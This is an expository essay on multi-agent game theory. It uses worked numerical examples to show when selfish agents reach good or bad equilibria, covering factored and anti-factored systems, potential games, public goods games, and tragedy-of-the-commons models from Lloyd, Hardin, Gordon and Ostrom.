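In a factored system, any outcome that maximises G is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that cannot raise G by changing its action alone cannot raise its own utility that way either. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) gives this result for potential games whose potential function is the system's welfare. Greedy agents who reach the best outcome therefore have no reason to leave it, unlike prisoners who reach mutual cooperation. If the agents change their actions one at a time, each for its own benefit, G rises at every step. With finitely many outcomes, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

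The guarantee no longer holds when several agents change their actions at once. Suppose a phone call drops and both people want to resume it. Let G, and each person's private utility, be 1 if exactly one of them calls back and 0 otherwise. At first, both wait. Each would do better by calling while the other waits, so both call and get a busy signal. Now each would do better by waiting. If they keep responding to each other's last move, G stays at 0, its minimum, although the system is factored.

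Even agents who take turns can get stuck. Suppose two colleagues each choose between an old program (0) and a new one (1), and can exchange files only if they choose the same one. Both have G as their private utility:

| First colleague | Second colleague | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both colleagues use the old program, either one who switches alone lowers G from 1 to 0 and lowers her own utility too. So (0,0) is a Nash equilibrium, although both would be better off at (1,1). Raising G at (1,1) from 2 to 2,000 would not help, since they can only get there by switching together. The game is not coordinated, because all intelligences are 1 at both equilibria while G differs.

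Wolpert and Tumer state in the survey that the Nash equilibria of a factored system are local maxima of G. This is true by definition if "local" refers only to outcomes that one agent can reach by changing its own action. *Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter* (2013) uses this sense when it describes equilibria of potential games as local or global optima from which no single player can raise the global reward.

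If actions are numbers and "local" covers every small change, including changes by several agents at once, the claim can fail. Let two agents choose numbers between −1 and 1, and let both have the private utility

G = 3a_1a_2 − a_1² − a_2².

If one agent plays 0, the other's utility is minus the square of its own number, so its best choice is also 0. This makes (0,0) an equilibrium, with G = 0. But if both agents move to 0.1, G rises to 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. The point (0,0) is a saddle of G, meaning that G falls in some directions from it and rises in others.

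In their paper on payoff functions, Wolpert and Tumer again use "local maximum" but add that "critical point" is more precise. At a critical point, G has zero slope in every direction, and the point may be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle. Even this description fits only equilibria inside the agents' ranges. The point (1,1) in the same example is also an equilibrium, but G is still rising there when each agent reaches the limit of its range.

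*Efficient routing of multiple vehicles with no communications* shows the same difficulty in a practical problem. Vehicles that do not communicate serve requests that appear at random places. Each tries to reach as many requests as it can before the others, and when idle it returns to the point that minimises the average distance to the requests it has served. The global utility is minus the average waiting time. When requests are rare, the vehicles' resting points settle at a critical point of the average waiting time. The paper cannot rule out a saddle point, because each vehicle in effect follows the slope only with respect to its own position.

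In simulation, with nine vehicles and requests spread evenly over a square, the average wait still came very close to the theoretical best. The proof that the vehicles' utilities are aligned with the global utility is less convincing, because it argues only that a vehicle that wins more requests also shortens the average wait. A vehicle could also shorten the wait by reaching its usual requests sooner, without winning any new ones.

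An equilibrium of a factored system can even be a minimum of G. Suppose two people have to move a piano that neither can lift alone. Each has the private utility G, which is 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise. If neither lifts, neither can raise G by lifting alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium with G at its lowest value. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that a factored system can have no tragedy of the commons. They are right that no agent can profit at the expense of G, but the agents may still settle on an outcome that is bad for all of them.

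The piano equilibrium is fragile because if there is any chance that one person will lift, the other does better by lifting too. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that many poor equilibria of potential games are unstable in a similar way. They show that, apart from degenerate cases, equilibria in which players choose at random are saddle points of the potential function, which in a team game is G itself.

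The two colleagues are at such an equilibrium when each picks the new program with probability 1/3. Each then expects 2/3 from either program and has no reason to change. The expected value of G is also 2/3, lower than at either of the other equilibria. Expected G rises by 0.03 if both raise the probability by 0.1, and falls by 0.03 if one raises it by 0.1 while the other lowers it by 0.1. It doesn't change if only one colleague changes probability. The general proof also relies on expected G being linear in each player's own probabilities, so it has no curvature in those directions. Any curvature must come from joint changes, and it must be upward for some of these and downward for others.

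Piliouras and colleagues also study congestion games, in which players share resources that cost more as more players use them. Theorists have constructed congestion games with the worst possible equilibria. In one with three players, the bad equilibrium lies at the global maximum of the cost potential, the function that falls whenever a player reduces its own cost. If the world utility G were minus this potential, the game would be factored and would have an equilibrium at the minimum of G. As with the piano, the equilibrium depends on players being exactly indifferent between two actions, and players who learn by gradually shifting towards lower-cost actions move away from it.

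The colleagues who both use the old program get no such help. As long as each picks the new program with probability below 1/3, the other does better with the old one. Small experiments with the new program therefore die out, and gradual learners return to the old program, which gives them half of what they could have had.

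## When greedy play minimises the total and when it only lowers it

Wolpert and Tumer claim that greedy agents in weakly trivial systems can "actually minimize G". They call this well known but don't prove it or state when it holds, so the derivations below are not theirs and rest only on the algebra shown. Because they claim only that agents *can* minimise G, one example is enough to establish it.

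### An example with linear side effects

Each of n agents chooses a level of activity a_i between 0 and 1. An agent gets one unit of utility from each unit of its own activity, which also costs the other agents k units in total, in equal parts. So

g_i = a_i − (k/(n−1)) × (the sum of the other agents' actions).

Agent i's activity therefore adds a_i to its own utility and takes k·a_i from everyone else's. Adding this up over all the agents gives

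G = (1 − k) × (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n).

An agent cannot change what the others' activity costs it, so it always does best by choosing 1. This is true for every k, but the effect on the total is not the same for every k. With ten agents, the results are:

| k | Each agent's utility if all choose 1 | G if all choose 1 | G if all choose 0 | Greedy play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | maximises G |
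| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | has no effect on G |
| 3 | −2 | −20 | 0 | minimises G |

When k is 3, the lowest possible total is −20, because the actions can't add up to more than 10. All ten agents would have been better off if everyone had chosen 0. When k is 0.5, the agents also harm one another, but the same greedy play produces the highest possible total. Harmful side effects lower the total only if the harm exceeds the gain. The driver who saved four minutes by joining the main road and delayed the others by a total of 100 had a k of 25.

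The system is weakly trivial for every k because the world utility G is the sum of the private utilities. If k is below 1, the system is also factored, since an agent that raises its activity raises both its own utility and G. If k is above 1, the system is anti-factored, meaning a change by one agent alone raises that agent's private utility exactly when it lowers G. The system can be both weakly trivial and anti-factored because an agent that raises its activity gains while all the others lose.

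In their survey, Wolpert and Tumer call a system "anti-factored" when greed lowers G only in some situations. Suppose two agents each choose a number, G is the product, and each agent's utility depends only on its own number. If the first agent prefers higher numbers, its greed raises G when the second agent's number is positive and lowers G when that number is negative.

An anti-factored system is factored for the opposite goal, −G. Any outcome that minimises G is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and greedy agents who move one at a time lower G with every move. If the system has finitely many outcomes and only one equilibrium in definite actions, the agents must end up at the minimum of G.

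When there are several equilibria, greedy agents may stop before G reaches its minimum. In the example of the two colleagues who can exchange files only if they use the same program, let G be the utility of a competitor who loses whatever each colleague gains. The system is anti-factored for this G, which is not the sum of the colleagues' utilities. If they settle on the old program, G is −1, although the new program would have lowered it to −2.

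### Privately best and socially worst

In the linear example, the harm that an agent suffers does not depend on what it does itself. The same is true of a larger class of systems. Let u_i(a_i) be what agent i gets from its own action, and let c_i(a_i) be the total cost of that action to everybody else. If these costs simply add up, whatever the other agents do, then

G = [u_1(a_1) − c_1(a_1)] + … + [u_n(a_n) − c_n(a_n)].

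A greedy agent picks the action with the highest u_i. Each bracket depends on only one agent's action, so G is minimal exactly when every bracket is. Greedy play therefore minimises G exactly when each agent's privately best action is also its socially worst, the one with the lowest u_i − c_i. If several actions tie for the highest u_i, the agent might pick any of them, so all of them would have to be socially worst.

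For example, the commuters in a town can walk, cycle or drive. A commuter gets a utility of 0 from walking, 2 from cycling and 3 from driving. Walking and cycling don't affect the others, but driving lowers their combined utility by 8, so the net contributions to G are 0, 2 and −5. Everyone drives because it gives them the highest private utility, and this minimises G because driving contributes the least to it. The system is not anti-factored, because a commuter who switches from walking to cycling raises both her own utility and G. Greedy play minimises G whenever each agent's privately best option is also the one that contributes least to G.

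If the condition fails for some agents, greedy play may lower the total without minimising it. Suppose that five of the ten agents in the linear example do little harm, with a k of 0.5, and the other five have a k of 3. All ten still choose 1, so G is 5 × 0.5 − 5 × 2 = −7.5. The best total is 2.5, when only the first five choose 1, and the worst is −10, when only the other five do.

Adding an action that nobody will take is also enough to stop greedy play from literally minimising the total. For example, each commuter could have a fourth option, to park her car across the road, which is worth −1 to her and lowers the others' utility by 20. Everyone would still drive, so G would be unchanged, but it would no longer be at its minimum. Real drivers have this option, so Wolpert and Tumer's rush-hour freeway is not literally at a minimum of world utility. The drivers could make the total much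 worse by all stopping where they are, but they don't because each of them would be late too.

Agents who can adjust their actions smoothly also often leave the total above its minimum. In the example of the two workshops that share a wall, when noise costs the neighbour 4 per hour, the greedy owners each run their machine for six hours and the total is 24. It would be 0 if neither machine ran. If the noise costs the neighbour 13 per hour, every hour of running lowers the total. The owners still stop at six hours, with a total of −84, although seven hours each would lower it to −112.

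Greedy play lowers G without minimising it wherever an agent stops because it has nothing more to gain, as when a herder adds cattle until one more would not be profitable. Going slightly further would barely reduce the agent's own utility but would still hurt the others, so G would fall further. The exception is an agent that has reached a limit. If a by-law forbids running the machines for more than six hours, then six hours each is the worst outcome the owners can produce, and greedy play minimises G. The owners would have run them for six hours anyway, so the by-law only removes the worse outcomes.

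### Potential functions

In the linear example, the agents behave as if they all wanted to maximise the sum of their actions. That sum is a potential function φ: when one agent alone changes its action, φ changes by the same amount as that agent's utility. If agent i raises its activity by 0.2 while the others keep theirs fixed, both its utility g_i and φ rise by 0.2. This condition is stricter than the one for the ordinal potential of a factored system, which only has to change in the same direction as the agent's utility. When side effects add up, φ is the sum of the private parts, u_1(a_1) + … + u_n(a_n).

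Yildiz's MIT lecture slides, *Potential Games* (2024), use the term "improvement path" for a series of moves in which one agent at a time switches to an action it prefers. Each step raises φ, just as it raises G in a factored system, so in a finite game the path ends at an equilibrium.

With ten agents, k = 3 and only the actions 0 and 1, the path from all zeros to all ones has ten steps. At each step φ rises by 1 and G falls by 2. Each agent gains 1 when it switches from 0 to 1 and loses 1/3 when each of the other nine switches, so it ends up 2 below where it started.

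The potential function φ determines where greedy agents end up, but it does not measure how well off they are there. In the linear example, G is (1 − k) times φ, so the agents climb φ in the same way whether this raises G (k < 1) or lowers it (k > 1).

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) give a general account of this separation in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*. They split any finite game into three parts, one of which they call the nonstrategic component. *Decomposition of games* (2019) explains that in a game consisting only of this part, each player's payoff depends only on the other players' choices. The term with k in the linear example is of this kind. Changing the nonstrategic component leaves every equilibrium where it was, but it can change how efficient the equilibria are. Candogan and colleagues prove that one can always choose this component so that the Nash equilibria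 are exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the linear example, setting k to 0 does this, because each agent then gets its highest possible utility when all choose 1.

One can also make any equilibrium the outcome with the lowest total. Take a finite game with n agents and a Nash equilibrium e in pure strategies, and give each agent a bonus of M whenever at least one other agent departs from e. No agent can affect its own bonus, so incentives don't change and e remains an equilibrium. Nobody receives the bonus at e, but at least n − 1 agents receive it at every other outcome, so e has the lowest total if M is large enough. Replacing the bonus with an equally large fine would give e the highest total. The agents' incentives alone therefore don't determine whether an equilibrium has the highest or the lowest total.

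The linear example does not depend on exact numbers either. Candogan and colleagues show that if the utilities in two games never differ by more than ε, then at an equilibrium of one game no player could gain more than 2ε by switching actions in the other. Suppose the true utilities in the example with ten agents, k = 3 and two actions differ from the formula by less than 0.1. Choosing 1 had an advantage of 1 unit, and the deviations can reduce it by at most 0.2, so everyone still chooses 1. The total at all ones was at least 2 lower than any other total, and the deviations can change the difference between two totals by less than 2, so all ones still minimises G.

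### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the harm from a defection depends on what the victim does, so the condition for additive side effects does not apply directly. But with only three different totals, it is easy to check them all. Mutual defection gives 2P, a lone defection T + S and mutual cooperation 2R. Since P is less than R, mutual defection always totals less than mutual cooperation. It is the lowest total in the game exactly when

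2P ≤ T + S.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this holds, since 2 is less than 5. If a lone cooperator gets −10 instead of 0, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and both players still defect, but T + S is now −5, so the condition fails. The table lists the totals for both versions, along with a potential function set to 0 at mutual cooperation.

| Outcome | φ, with S = 0 | Sum, with S = 0 | φ, with S = −10 | Sum, with S = −10 |
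|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| one defects | 2 | 5 | 2 | −5 |
| both defect | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

In the second version, the first defection lowers the total by 11. The second raises it by 7, because the exploited player gains 11 by defecting while the other player loses only 4. Greedy play still lowers the total from 6 to 2, but the total reaches its minimum of −5 after the first defection, before play ends.

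The two versions differ in how much a player's own defection protects it from the other player's. When S is 0, the other player's defection lowers a cooperator's payoff by 3 and a defector's by 4. When S is −10, it lowers a cooperator's payoff by 13 and a defector's by 4, so a player who defects avoids most of the harm. If the harm were the same for cooperators and defectors, R − S would equal T − P, so T + S would equal R + P. That is more than 2P, so mutual defection would always minimise the sum.

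So not every prisoner's dilemma is anti-factored. The first defection lowers the total if T + S < 2R, and the second lowers it if 2P < T + S. The game is anti-factored when both conditions hold. Rescaling one player's utilities, as in the earlier example where Column's were multiplied by ten, doesn't change anyone's behaviour, but it can also mean that mutual defection no longer has the lowest total.

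### The linear public goods game

Economists often study the same conflict with more than two people in a public goods game. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whatever each put in. A token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 to every player. If player i contributes x_i,

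g_i = 20 − x_i + 0.4 × (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4).

A player who contributes one more token loses 0.6, so greedy players contribute nothing. But the other three gain 1.2 between them, so the total rises by 0.6. The four utilities sum to G = 80 + 0.6 × (total contributions). Greedy play gives the lowest possible total, 80, while full contribution would give 128.

This is the linear example with keeping a token as the activity. Keeping a token gives its owner 0.6 more than contributing it and lowers the others' combined payoff by 1.2, twice as much, so k is 2. For n players and a multiplier m, greedy play minimises the total whenever m lies strictly between 1 and n. If m is below 1, the pot returns less than the players put in, so greedy players maximise the total by keeping their tokens. If m is above n, each token returns more than its own value to the player who contributes it, so greedy players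 contribute everything and again maximise the total.

Reaching the lowest possible total does not always mean a large loss. The players who contribute nothing still have the 20 tokens they started with, and the best total is only 1.6 times as high as theirs. *Cities at Play* (2026) describes a model of how people choose neighbourhoods in which the loss is far larger. At the only equilibrium, everyone lives in the same neighbourhood and total welfare is 2δ, where δ is a small positive number, while the best possible total is 1 + δ. At δ = 0.01 the best total is about 50 times as high as the equilibrium total, and the ratio grows without limit as δ approaches zero. The example does not establish that 2δ is the lowest possible welfare, but the residents' loss is large either way.

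### Whether each agent's own utility falls to its minimum

Wolpert and colleagues make a stronger claim in their report on the bar problem. They describe a tragedy of the commons as a case where the agents' efforts produce behaviour that "minimizes each agent's utility" and therefore minimises the sum. Minimising every agent's utility does minimise the sum, but a Nash equilibrium can minimise every agent's utility only in a special case.

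If agent i's utility at an equilibrium is the lowest possible, then none of its other actions would give it less. None would give it more either, because it is at an equilibrium. So all its actions give it the same utility.

The standard examples are different. In the linear example with k = 3, each agent ends up with −2, but would have had −3 if it alone had chosen 0. A prisoner who defects gets 1, while a lone cooperator gets 0. In the public goods game, each player keeps 20, but a player who put all 20 tokens into an otherwise empty pot would have 8. In all three, greedy agents end up worse off than if they had all cooperated, but better off than if they had cooperated alone.

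*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) contains a small game where greedy play can minimise the total. Two players each show a coin. One wins 1 from the other if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. Either player can also stand the coin on its edge, which gives both −1 whatever the other player does. If both choose the edge, each gets the lowest payoff in the game, and neither can do better alone. The paper calls this the unique Nash equilibrium, but it is unique only if players can't randomise. If both toss their coins fairly, neither can gain by changing, and each gets 0 on average. The edge equilibrium is also fragile, since showing heads is never worse than the edge and is sometimes better.

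Greedy play comes very close to minimising the total in one version of the simulated bar, which Wolpert and colleagues ran with only one valuable night. With x visitors, that night is worth 7x·e^(−x/6) in total, which peaks at about 15.5 with six visitors. Under the equal split each visitor gets 7e^(−x/6), which is always more than the zero available on other nights, so every agent prefers to go. If all 168 do, the total is less than a billionth, just above the minimum of 0. Each agent then gets about 5 × 10^(−12), barely more than it would get on a worthless night. A learning program could hardly detect such a difference, so some agents would probably keep trying other nights.

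With seven equally valuable nights, greedy play lowers the total but does not minimise it. The even spread still gives a total of about 3.1, compared with almost nothing if all 168 agents chose the same night. Choosing nights at random would do slightly better, with an average total of about 3.5. This may explain why performance under the equal split got worse over time, as agents who began by choosing almost at random learned to avoid the busier nights.

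### Equilibria and learning

Greedy agents can stop at an equilibrium, but they may not reach one. Reaching one is easy when each agent has a dominant action. In the linear example, an agent only has to learn that playing 1 gives it more utility than playing 0, which is true whatever the others do. More generally, *Decomposition of games* notes that potential games behave well under the most common learning procedures.

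Greedy play can fail to minimise the total cost when each agent's best action depends on what the others do, as in Wolpert and Tumer's simplest network. Two routers each have one packet to send. Each can use a shared link, whose total cost is 1 for one packet and 8 for two, or its own second link, at a cost of 2. Neither knows what the other will do. If each expects to be alone on the shared link, both choose it, and the total cost is 8 instead of the 4 it would have been on their second links.

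A total cost of 8 is the highest possible, so G, which is minus the total cost, is at its minimum. This is not an equilibrium, because each router has a cost of 4 and could reduce it to 2 by switching. At equilibrium, one router uses the shared link at a cost of 1 and the other has a cost of 2, for a total of 3, the lowest possible. These routers minimise G because each wrongly predicts the other's choice. If they took turns responding to each other, they would maximise it. If both keep responding at once to the other's last choice, the total alternates between 8 and 4 and never reaches 3.

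In some games, greedy agents cannot settle on definite actions. Candogan and colleagues use the term "harmonic" for the part of a game that makes players cycle through their actions, as in rock-paper-scissors. Games with only harmonic and nonstrategic parts almost never have an equilibrium in definite actions, but they always have one in which each player picks among all its actions with equal probability.

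The road-sharing game combines such a chase with a more ordinary conflict. Three drivers choose between two roads. When the first two share a road, the first loses 1 and the second gains 1, so the second keeps following the first. The third driver loses 2 for each of the others on her road. The first two drivers' utilities always cancel, so the summed world utility equals the third driver's utility.

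The third driver starts alone on one road and the other two start together on the other, so G is 0, its maximum. The first driver moves to the third driver's road, and G falls to −2. The second follows, and G falls to −4, its minimum. The third driver then moves to the empty road, G returns to 0, and the cycle repeats. Every move benefits the driver who makes it. Greedy play in this game therefore reaches the minimum and maximum of G equally often.

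Agents may also keep cycling in a game where they could reach an equilibrium. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* deals with games where, from any starting point, some sequence of greedy moves by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium. Other sequences in the same game may cycle, even if every player always picks its best improvement. A scheduler that restricts the order of moves can guarantee that the players reach an equilibrium, but this improves G only if the equilibrium is good. In the linear example with k = 3, agents who never settled would have a higher total than those who did.

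## The tragedy of the commons as a model of overuse

The best-known example of selfish agents lowering their own total utility is a pasture that many herders use. Wolpert and Tumer take the name "tragedy of the commons" from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, citing his 1968 essay and a reply from 1969. William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, had already made the argument in *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* (1833). In a passage that the magazine *The Land* reprints, he asked, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?"

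Lloyd compared a common with a private field. A farmer who puts more cattle into his own fully stocked field gains nothing, because they eat grass that his other cattle would have eaten. On a common, the added cattle eat grass that would have fed everybody's cattle, so their owner bears only a small part of the loss. A farmer using a common therefore keeps adding cattle after the owner of a private field would have stopped.

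Lloyd argued that private fields and commons both have a "point of saturation", beyond which adding another animal doesn't pay, but that a common reaches it with more cattle. If the owners of several fully stocked fields opened them up as one common, he wrote, the point would rise at once. The amount of grass would be the same, but each farmer would bear less of the cost of an extra cow.

### Hardin's herdsman in symbols

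Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagines a pasture open to all. This may work well enough for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep down the numbers of people and animals. Once those checks are gone, each herdsman considers adding one more animal. He would get all the proceeds from its sale, but all the herdsmen would share the harm from overgrazing. So he adds an animal, then another, and so does everybody else.

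Suppose an extra animal earns its owner 1 and does total damage c, which falls equally on all n herders, including the owner. The owner's net gain is 1 − c/n and the group's is 1 − c. The owner profits if c < n and the group loses if c > 1, so there is a tragedy when

1 < c < n.

With ten herders and c = 3, each herder suffers damage of 0.3. The owner is 0.7 better off, the other nine lose 2.7 between them, and the total falls by 2. This is the earlier example with linear side effects, now with k = 2.7/0.7, or about 3.9.

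Whether a herder gains by adding an animal depends on both the damage c and the number of herders who share it. Suppose c is 3 and an extra animal earns its owner 1. With two herders, each would bear 1.5 of the damage, so neither would add one. Three herders would be indifferent. With four, the owner would bear 0.75 and gain 0.25, although the total damage is still 3.

Lloyd divided the loss differently, in proportion to the cattle each farmer already had on the common. A farmer who owns a fraction s of the herd then bears a loss of s × c and profits only if s is less than 1/c. At c = 3, anyone with more than a third of the cattle has reason to stop, while farmers with smaller shares keep adding cattle.

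Hardin's own figures do not quite meet the condition. He put the owner's gain at nearly +1 and the owner's share of the damage at a fraction of −1, which makes the total damage c equal to 1. With ten herders, the owner gains a net 0.9 and the other nine lose 0.9 between them. This is a transfer from the neighbours to the owner, and the total stays the same, or falls very slightly if the gain is just under 1. For the total to fall by much, the animal must do more damage than it earns. Hardin's discussion of overgrazing implies this, but his arithmetic leaves it out.

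Hardin's main concern, like Lloyd's, was the growth of the human population, but he also applied the argument to pollution. The encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons* calls this case a "negative commons", in which people put something harmful into a shared resource instead of taking something useful out. The same condition applies. If a factory saves 1 by dumping its waste in a lake, and does total damage c to the n factories that draw water from the lake, it profits at the group's expense when c is between 1 and n.

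### Diminishing returns

In reality c is not fixed. One more cow does almost no harm on an empty pasture and a great deal on a crowded one. A simple model that allows for this has each user i take an amount x_i of the resource. If X is the total that all users take, each unit is worth 1 − X to whoever takes it, so

g_i = x_i(1 − X) and G = X(1 − X).

The world utility G is 0 when nobody uses the resource. It rises to its maximum of 1/4 at X = 1/2, returns to 0 at X = 1 and is negative beyond that.

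A user who takes slightly more gains 1 − X per extra unit. But the extra use also lowers the value of what she was already taking, which costs her x_i per extra unit. She stops when the two are equal, at x_i = 1 − X. Since 1 − X is the same for everyone, all users take the same amount x, and x = 1 − nx. Hence

x = 1/(n+1), X = n/(n+1) and G = n/(n+1)².

| Users | Each user takes | Total use | Each user's utility | G | Share of the best total |
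|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.1111 | 0.222 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.0083 | 0.083 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 4% |

Two users lose little by acting selfishly, but a hundred lose almost everything the resource could have given them.

The condition 1 < c < n reappears here. An extra unit earns 1 − X and lowers the value of all X units, so it does total damage X. The damage per unit of earnings is c = X/(1 − X), which equals 1 at the best level of use, X = 1/2, and n at the equilibrium, X = n/(n+1). The tragedy therefore covers the whole range between the best level and the equilibrium, where greedy users stop adding units. Hardin's figures, with c = 1, fit a pasture stocked at exactly the best level. The next animal barely reduces the group's total and still benefits its owner, and each one after that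 does more damage.

If ten users at the equilibrium all cut their use from 1/11 to 1/20, each one's utility triples, from 0.0083 to 0.025. If only one of them makes the cut, total utility still rises by more than a third, but hers falls by a fifth while each of the others gains 45 per cent.

As the number of users grows, the total falls towards zero. It could be much lower. If each of ten users took a full unit, X would be 10 and G would be −90. Greedy users never go that far, because any of them can take nothing and have a utility of 0. Wolpert and Tumer describe this kind of guaranteed minimum, and here selfish play brings the total down almost to it. Economists call what a resource yields beyond the cost of using it "rent", and its loss through competition among users "rent dissipation".

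### Gordon's open-access fishery

H. Scott Gordon analysed the case with unlimited entry fourteen years before Hardin's essay. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries occurs because the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Copes (1972), in *Factor Rents, Sole Ownership, and the Optimum Level of Fisheries Exploitation*, describes the mechanism, in which more labour and capital come in as long as the marginal operator earns a rent.

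Suppose that when E boats fish a bay, each lands fish worth 100 − E thousand pounds a year. A boat costs 20 thousand pounds a year to run, including what the crew and the owner's money could have earned elsewhere. All amounts below are in thousands of pounds.

| Boats | Catch per boat | Total catch | Total cost | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
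| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

Rent is highest with forty boats, and the catch is largest with fifty. With open access, the fleet grows to eighty, because the eightieth boat still covers its costs. Those eighty boats together land a third less fish than forty would. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* attributes to Gordon the general points that the highest profit takes less fishing effort than the largest catch, and that competition dissipates the rent when there is no clear ownership.

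This example is the previous section's model on a larger scale. With E = 80X, the rent is 6,400 × X(1 − X), and open access corresponds to so many users that X approaches 1. In both Gordon's result and Lloyd's point of saturation, users stop where more use no longer benefits them. Hardin's herdsmen add animals without limit, which would require c to stay below n however crowded the pasture became.

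When rent is zero, each crew still earns as much as it could elsewhere, but the fishery adds nothing to that. Rent can also fall to zero without depleting the fish. If a boat costs 60 thousand to run, entry stops at forty boats, where the rent is zero even though a few more boats would still increase the catch. Twenty boats would have earned a rent of 400 thousand. Gordon's loss is therefore primarily a loss of income, which may or may not come with depletion.

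Summing the fishers' utilities also leaves out the people who buy fish. A single owner of every boat might restrict the catch to push up its price, which would raise the rent at the customers' expense. If G includes the customers, the fleet that maximises rent may be too small.

### Stocks that regrow

In the bay example, the catch depended only on this year's boats, but fish that escape this year breed and add to next year's stock. In *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, Copeland and Taylor build their model around time because they think the key externality in renewable resources arises over time.

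Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish. When the stock is S tonnes, it grows by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/100) tonnes a year. The stock doesn't grow when the lake is full, because food is short, and it grows slowly when the lake is nearly empty, because few fish are left to breed. Growth is fastest at 50 tonnes, when the stock gains 10 tonnes a year.

Each boat catches 1 per cent of the stock a year. The stock, S, is steady when the catch equals the growth, which happens at S = 100 − 2.5 × (number of boats). Twenty boats hold the stock at 50 tonnes and catch 10 tonnes a year. Thirty boats hold it at 25 tonnes and catch 7.5 tonnes a year. With forty boats, the catch exceeds the growth at every stock level, and the stock slowly declines toward zero.

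Suppose a boat's yearly cost equals the value of a quarter of a tonne of fish. New boats arrive as long as each catches more than that, so in the long run the stock settles at 25 tonnes with 30 boats, whose catch of 7.5 tonnes exactly covers their costs. If better engines halve the cost, the fleet grows to 35 boats, the stock halves to 12.5 tonnes, and the catch falls to about 4.4 tonnes, but the crews still earn no rent.

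A tonne of fish left in the water when the stock is at 25 tonnes becomes about 1.2 tonnes a year later. A sole owner would get all of that. One crew out of thirty could expect about 0.04 tonnes, even if the fleet caught all of it, so it does better to take the tonne now. Taking it also leaves fewer fish for people who are not yet fishing, just as routers that clear today's packets leave congestion for tomorrow's. This later harm lowers G only if G counts those later users.

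In this lake, open access never wipes out the fish as long as fishing costs something, because crews leave when their catches get too small. That protection fails if catches stay high while the stock shrinks, as can happen with fish that gather in shoals that are easy to find. A fleet that always takes 11 tonnes a year will empty the lake from any starting point, since the stock never grows by more than 10 tonnes a year. A fleet that always takes 8 tonnes can continue indefinitely if the stock starts at 50. If disease first cuts the stock to 20, the fish add only 6.4 tonnes a year and the same catch wipes them out.

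Collapse can also follow if the fish need a minimum stock to breed successfully. Suppose they need 20 tonnes. With the older engines, fishing stops being profitable at 25 tonnes, which leaves a margin of 5 tonnes, a thin one if crews are slow to sell their boats. With the cheaper engines, fishing is profitable down to 12.5 tonnes, so the fleet pushes the stock below the level it needs to recover while every boat is still making money.

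A sole owner doesn't always save the stock either. In the first version of the lake, the stock never grows by more than 40 per cent a year. If catching the fish cost nothing and the owner could earn 50 per cent a year on the proceeds, he would make more money by selling them all immediately. This would harm no other fisher, but it would leave no fish for people who wanted them later.

### Hardin's remedy and Crowe's reply

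Hardin thought that the problems of population and pollution had no technical solution. He proposed coercion, such as taxes and prohibitions, that most of the people affected had agreed to. Crowe (1969), in *The Tragedy of the Common Revisited*, replied that Hardin was passing the problem to politics, where social scientists increasingly saw no solution either. According to Crowe, Hardin assumed that people share a standard for weighing unlike goods against each other, that coercion works once they agree on it, and that officials will keep protecting the commons.

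The shared standard amounts to a world utility. To decide how many cattle are too many, the herders must agree on how much one person's milk counts against another's wildlife. Crowe doubted that Americans still had enough values in common. He argued that people can compromise over interests but see compromise over values as heresy. He also doubted that a state could keep up coercion, short of genocide, if about 10 per cent of its population actively resisted.

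These two objections draw heavily on conditions in the United States in the 1960s, including the Vietnam War and unrest in cities and on campuses. The objection about officials applies more widely. Crowe describes a cycle in which public outcry leads to a new agency, the public relaxes, and organised interests then turn the agency to their own purposes, until it recruits its staff from the industry it regulates.

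The herdsman's arithmetic helps explain why this could happen. Suppose a permit to pollute is worth 100 to one company and costs each of 10,000 citizens 0.05. The citizens lose 500 in total, but none would spend a day at a hearing to save 0.05, while the company would gladly pay a lawyer. Regulation does not remove the gap between private and total gain if the same gap determines who tries to influence the regulator.

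### Open access and governed commons

The main objection to Hardin's essay is that his pasture is not a typical common. A pasture "open to all" is open access, meaning that anyone may use it without limit or rule. *What Happens When Common Property Becomes Uncommon?* explains that the term "common" first referred to pasture on large European estates that only the farmers attached to the estate could use, and to woodland that belonged to a particular community.

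In the 1970s Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop argued that economists had misunderstood such arrangements by assuming that "everybody's property is nobody's property". Institutions based on common property had helped people manage natural resources since prehistory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had kept pastures, forests and irrigation systems in use for centuries under their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. In a review also published in 1990, David Feeny and three co-authors distinguished open access from private, communal and state property, and found successes and failures under all three kinds of ownership.

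A rule of this sort changes the game by changing the actions open to the users. If ten users of the shared resource may each take at most 1/20, each will take exactly that, and G reaches its maximum of 1/4. The resource, the number of users and their selfishness stay the same, and no one has to own the resource privately or hand it over to the state.

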